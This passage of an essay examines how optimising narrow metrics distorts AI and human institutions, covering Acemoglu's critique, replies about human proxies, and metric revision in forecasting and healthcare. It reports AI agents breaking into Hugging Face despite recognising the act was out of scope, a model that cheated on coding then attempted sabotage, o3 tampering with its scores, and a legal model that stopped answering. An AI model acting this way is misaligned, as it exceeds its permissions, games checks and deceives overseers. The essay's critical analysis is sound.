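*Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) argues that current AI methods in general succeed because they are extremely good at optimising metrics, and that this also causes the harm. Its examples include an algorithm that got popular teachers fired and essay-grading software that gave high marks to sophisticated nonsense. Case studies of harm can't show how often metrics work well. The paper also recommends combining several metrics, using outside audits and qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected, which assumes that organisations can use metrics more safely.

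The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the leading AI companies have built the same problem into general-purpose models. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that training for user approval, task completion and benchmark scores produces "distorted intelligence". His main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents wrote in their reasoning log that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it."

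Acemoglu suspects that the way companies train their models makes this worse. Companies adjust the whole model for each new skill, such as coding or legal work, so a bad habit learned from one metric may affect everything else. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure, because the models are too complex. In the Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to attempt sabotage, which gives his suspicion some support.

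He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to a clearly defined field such as legal work. The hurricane model supports this approach, but the legal model that stopped answering questions also worked in a single field and had a very simple reward. Hurricane forecasts are hard to game because they are scored against the storm's actual track, and legal advice has no equivalent check. Restricting a model to one field may limit how far bad behavior spreads, but that field still needs the right metric.

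Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should serve, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. That question would remain even if engineers removed every discrepancy between metrics and goals, because an employer could use a perfectly accurate metric of its profit and its workers could still be worse off.

### Human institutions use proxies too

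The simplest reply to these critics is that people were optimising bad metrics long before AI. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich who also responds to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, makes this point about mathematics. Universities judge young mathematicians by counting their papers and citations. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

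This reply is right to compare the AI with human decision-makers. The third premise is false wherever human decisions are worse than the AI's, even if the AI's metric is imperfect. The bail study suggests that this can happen, at least in simulation. A critic therefore needs to show that the AI's decisions are no better than people's, not only that the model is flawed.

But the reply doesn't show that AI is better, and replacing people with AI can also change how a flawed metric works. Suppose each of 100 caseworkers has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing the electricians' course. If their mistakes are independent, about 70 will still recommend it to suitable people. If they all follow one model that has a 30% chance of making the same mistake, either all of them recommend the course or none do. The average number who recommend it is the same, but if the model is wrong, hardly anyone takes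 the course and the service has no results that could reveal the mistake.

Reinforcement learning can also try millions of outputs, a far wider search than that of the job-training agencies, which found a few profitable tricks over several years. And some people refuse to follow a bad metric, as the staff in Corpus Christi did when they accepted applicants with worse prospects. The comparison between AI and human institutions therefore has to be made case by case, with evidence about both. Doğan wants mathematicians to change what their own institutions reward, and he doesn't use the comparison to excuse AI companies.

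### Models learn from more than recorded outcomes

A second reply challenges the first premise. Unlike the employment service's prediction tool, a modern language model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, including textbooks, arguments and proofs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that models get "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this material. He thinks later training mostly selects among these motivations rather than giving the model a single new goal. On this view, such a model does not pursue one number at all costs.

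A language model could help the shop assistant by explaining to the caseworker why a score of 0.12 can't reflect the value of a two-year course, and then looking up what electricians earn.

The reply is weaker than it first appears. Companies still train these models to raise scores, and Amodei lists sycophancy, deception and cheating among the behaviours researchers have seen. OpenAI's o3 tampered with its scores even though it could identify this as something users wouldn't want.

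Reading also can't provide outcomes that nobody has observed, such as the effect of a policy that no government has tried. An AI that runs its own experiments could discover these outcomes, and that would help a great deal with causal mistakes, but it would still have to wait for the results. Amodei accepts this and lists the speed of the outside world and a lack of data among the things that limit intelligence.

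This reply is strongest for proofs. A proof checker's score is essentially exact, so harder optimisation only makes the model more likely to find a valid proof. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, not that the statement was worth proving. A health ministry has no equivalent for its policies, though randomised trials come closest. The reply is therefore much stronger for solving a stated problem than for choosing which problems to solve or which policies to adopt.

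### How quickly can people revise a metric?

A third reply is that people can notice a bad metric and change it, which would make the fourth premise false. Hurricane forecasting again provides an example. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that cut the error to a third in a test on the 2025 season. Local 10 notes that the correction doesn't yet cover the groups of forecasts that professionals rely on most.

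The hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need is a similar success, because its manufacturer changed the label it was trained to predict. Epic took longer to act on its sepsis tool, which had been on sale for about four years when the 2021 study appeared. The company stopped selling the standard version only after that study and a series of news reports.

How well revision works depends largely on when people can check the goal.

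| Example | When the metric is available | When people can check the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day hurricane forecast | After five days | Within days of the storm |
| Employment of a 24-year-old at month six | After six months | After 16 years, for earnings at forty |
| Machine-checked proof | As soon as the checker finishes | After years or decades, as people study and teach the ideas |

In the first row, each storm gives developers a new test. In the second, the service will assign another 320,000 jobseekers (20,000 a year for 16 years) before it learns how the first ones did. A surrogate index could shorten the wait, and a randomised comparison would make the eventual answer more reliable, but each revision would still rest partly on a forecast.

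Someone also needs the authority and a reason to make the change. Long before the cabinet resigned, the falsely accused Dutch parents knew they had committed no fraud. Their complaints could have been an early check on the algorithm, but the system gave the parents no way to correct even the data about themselves.
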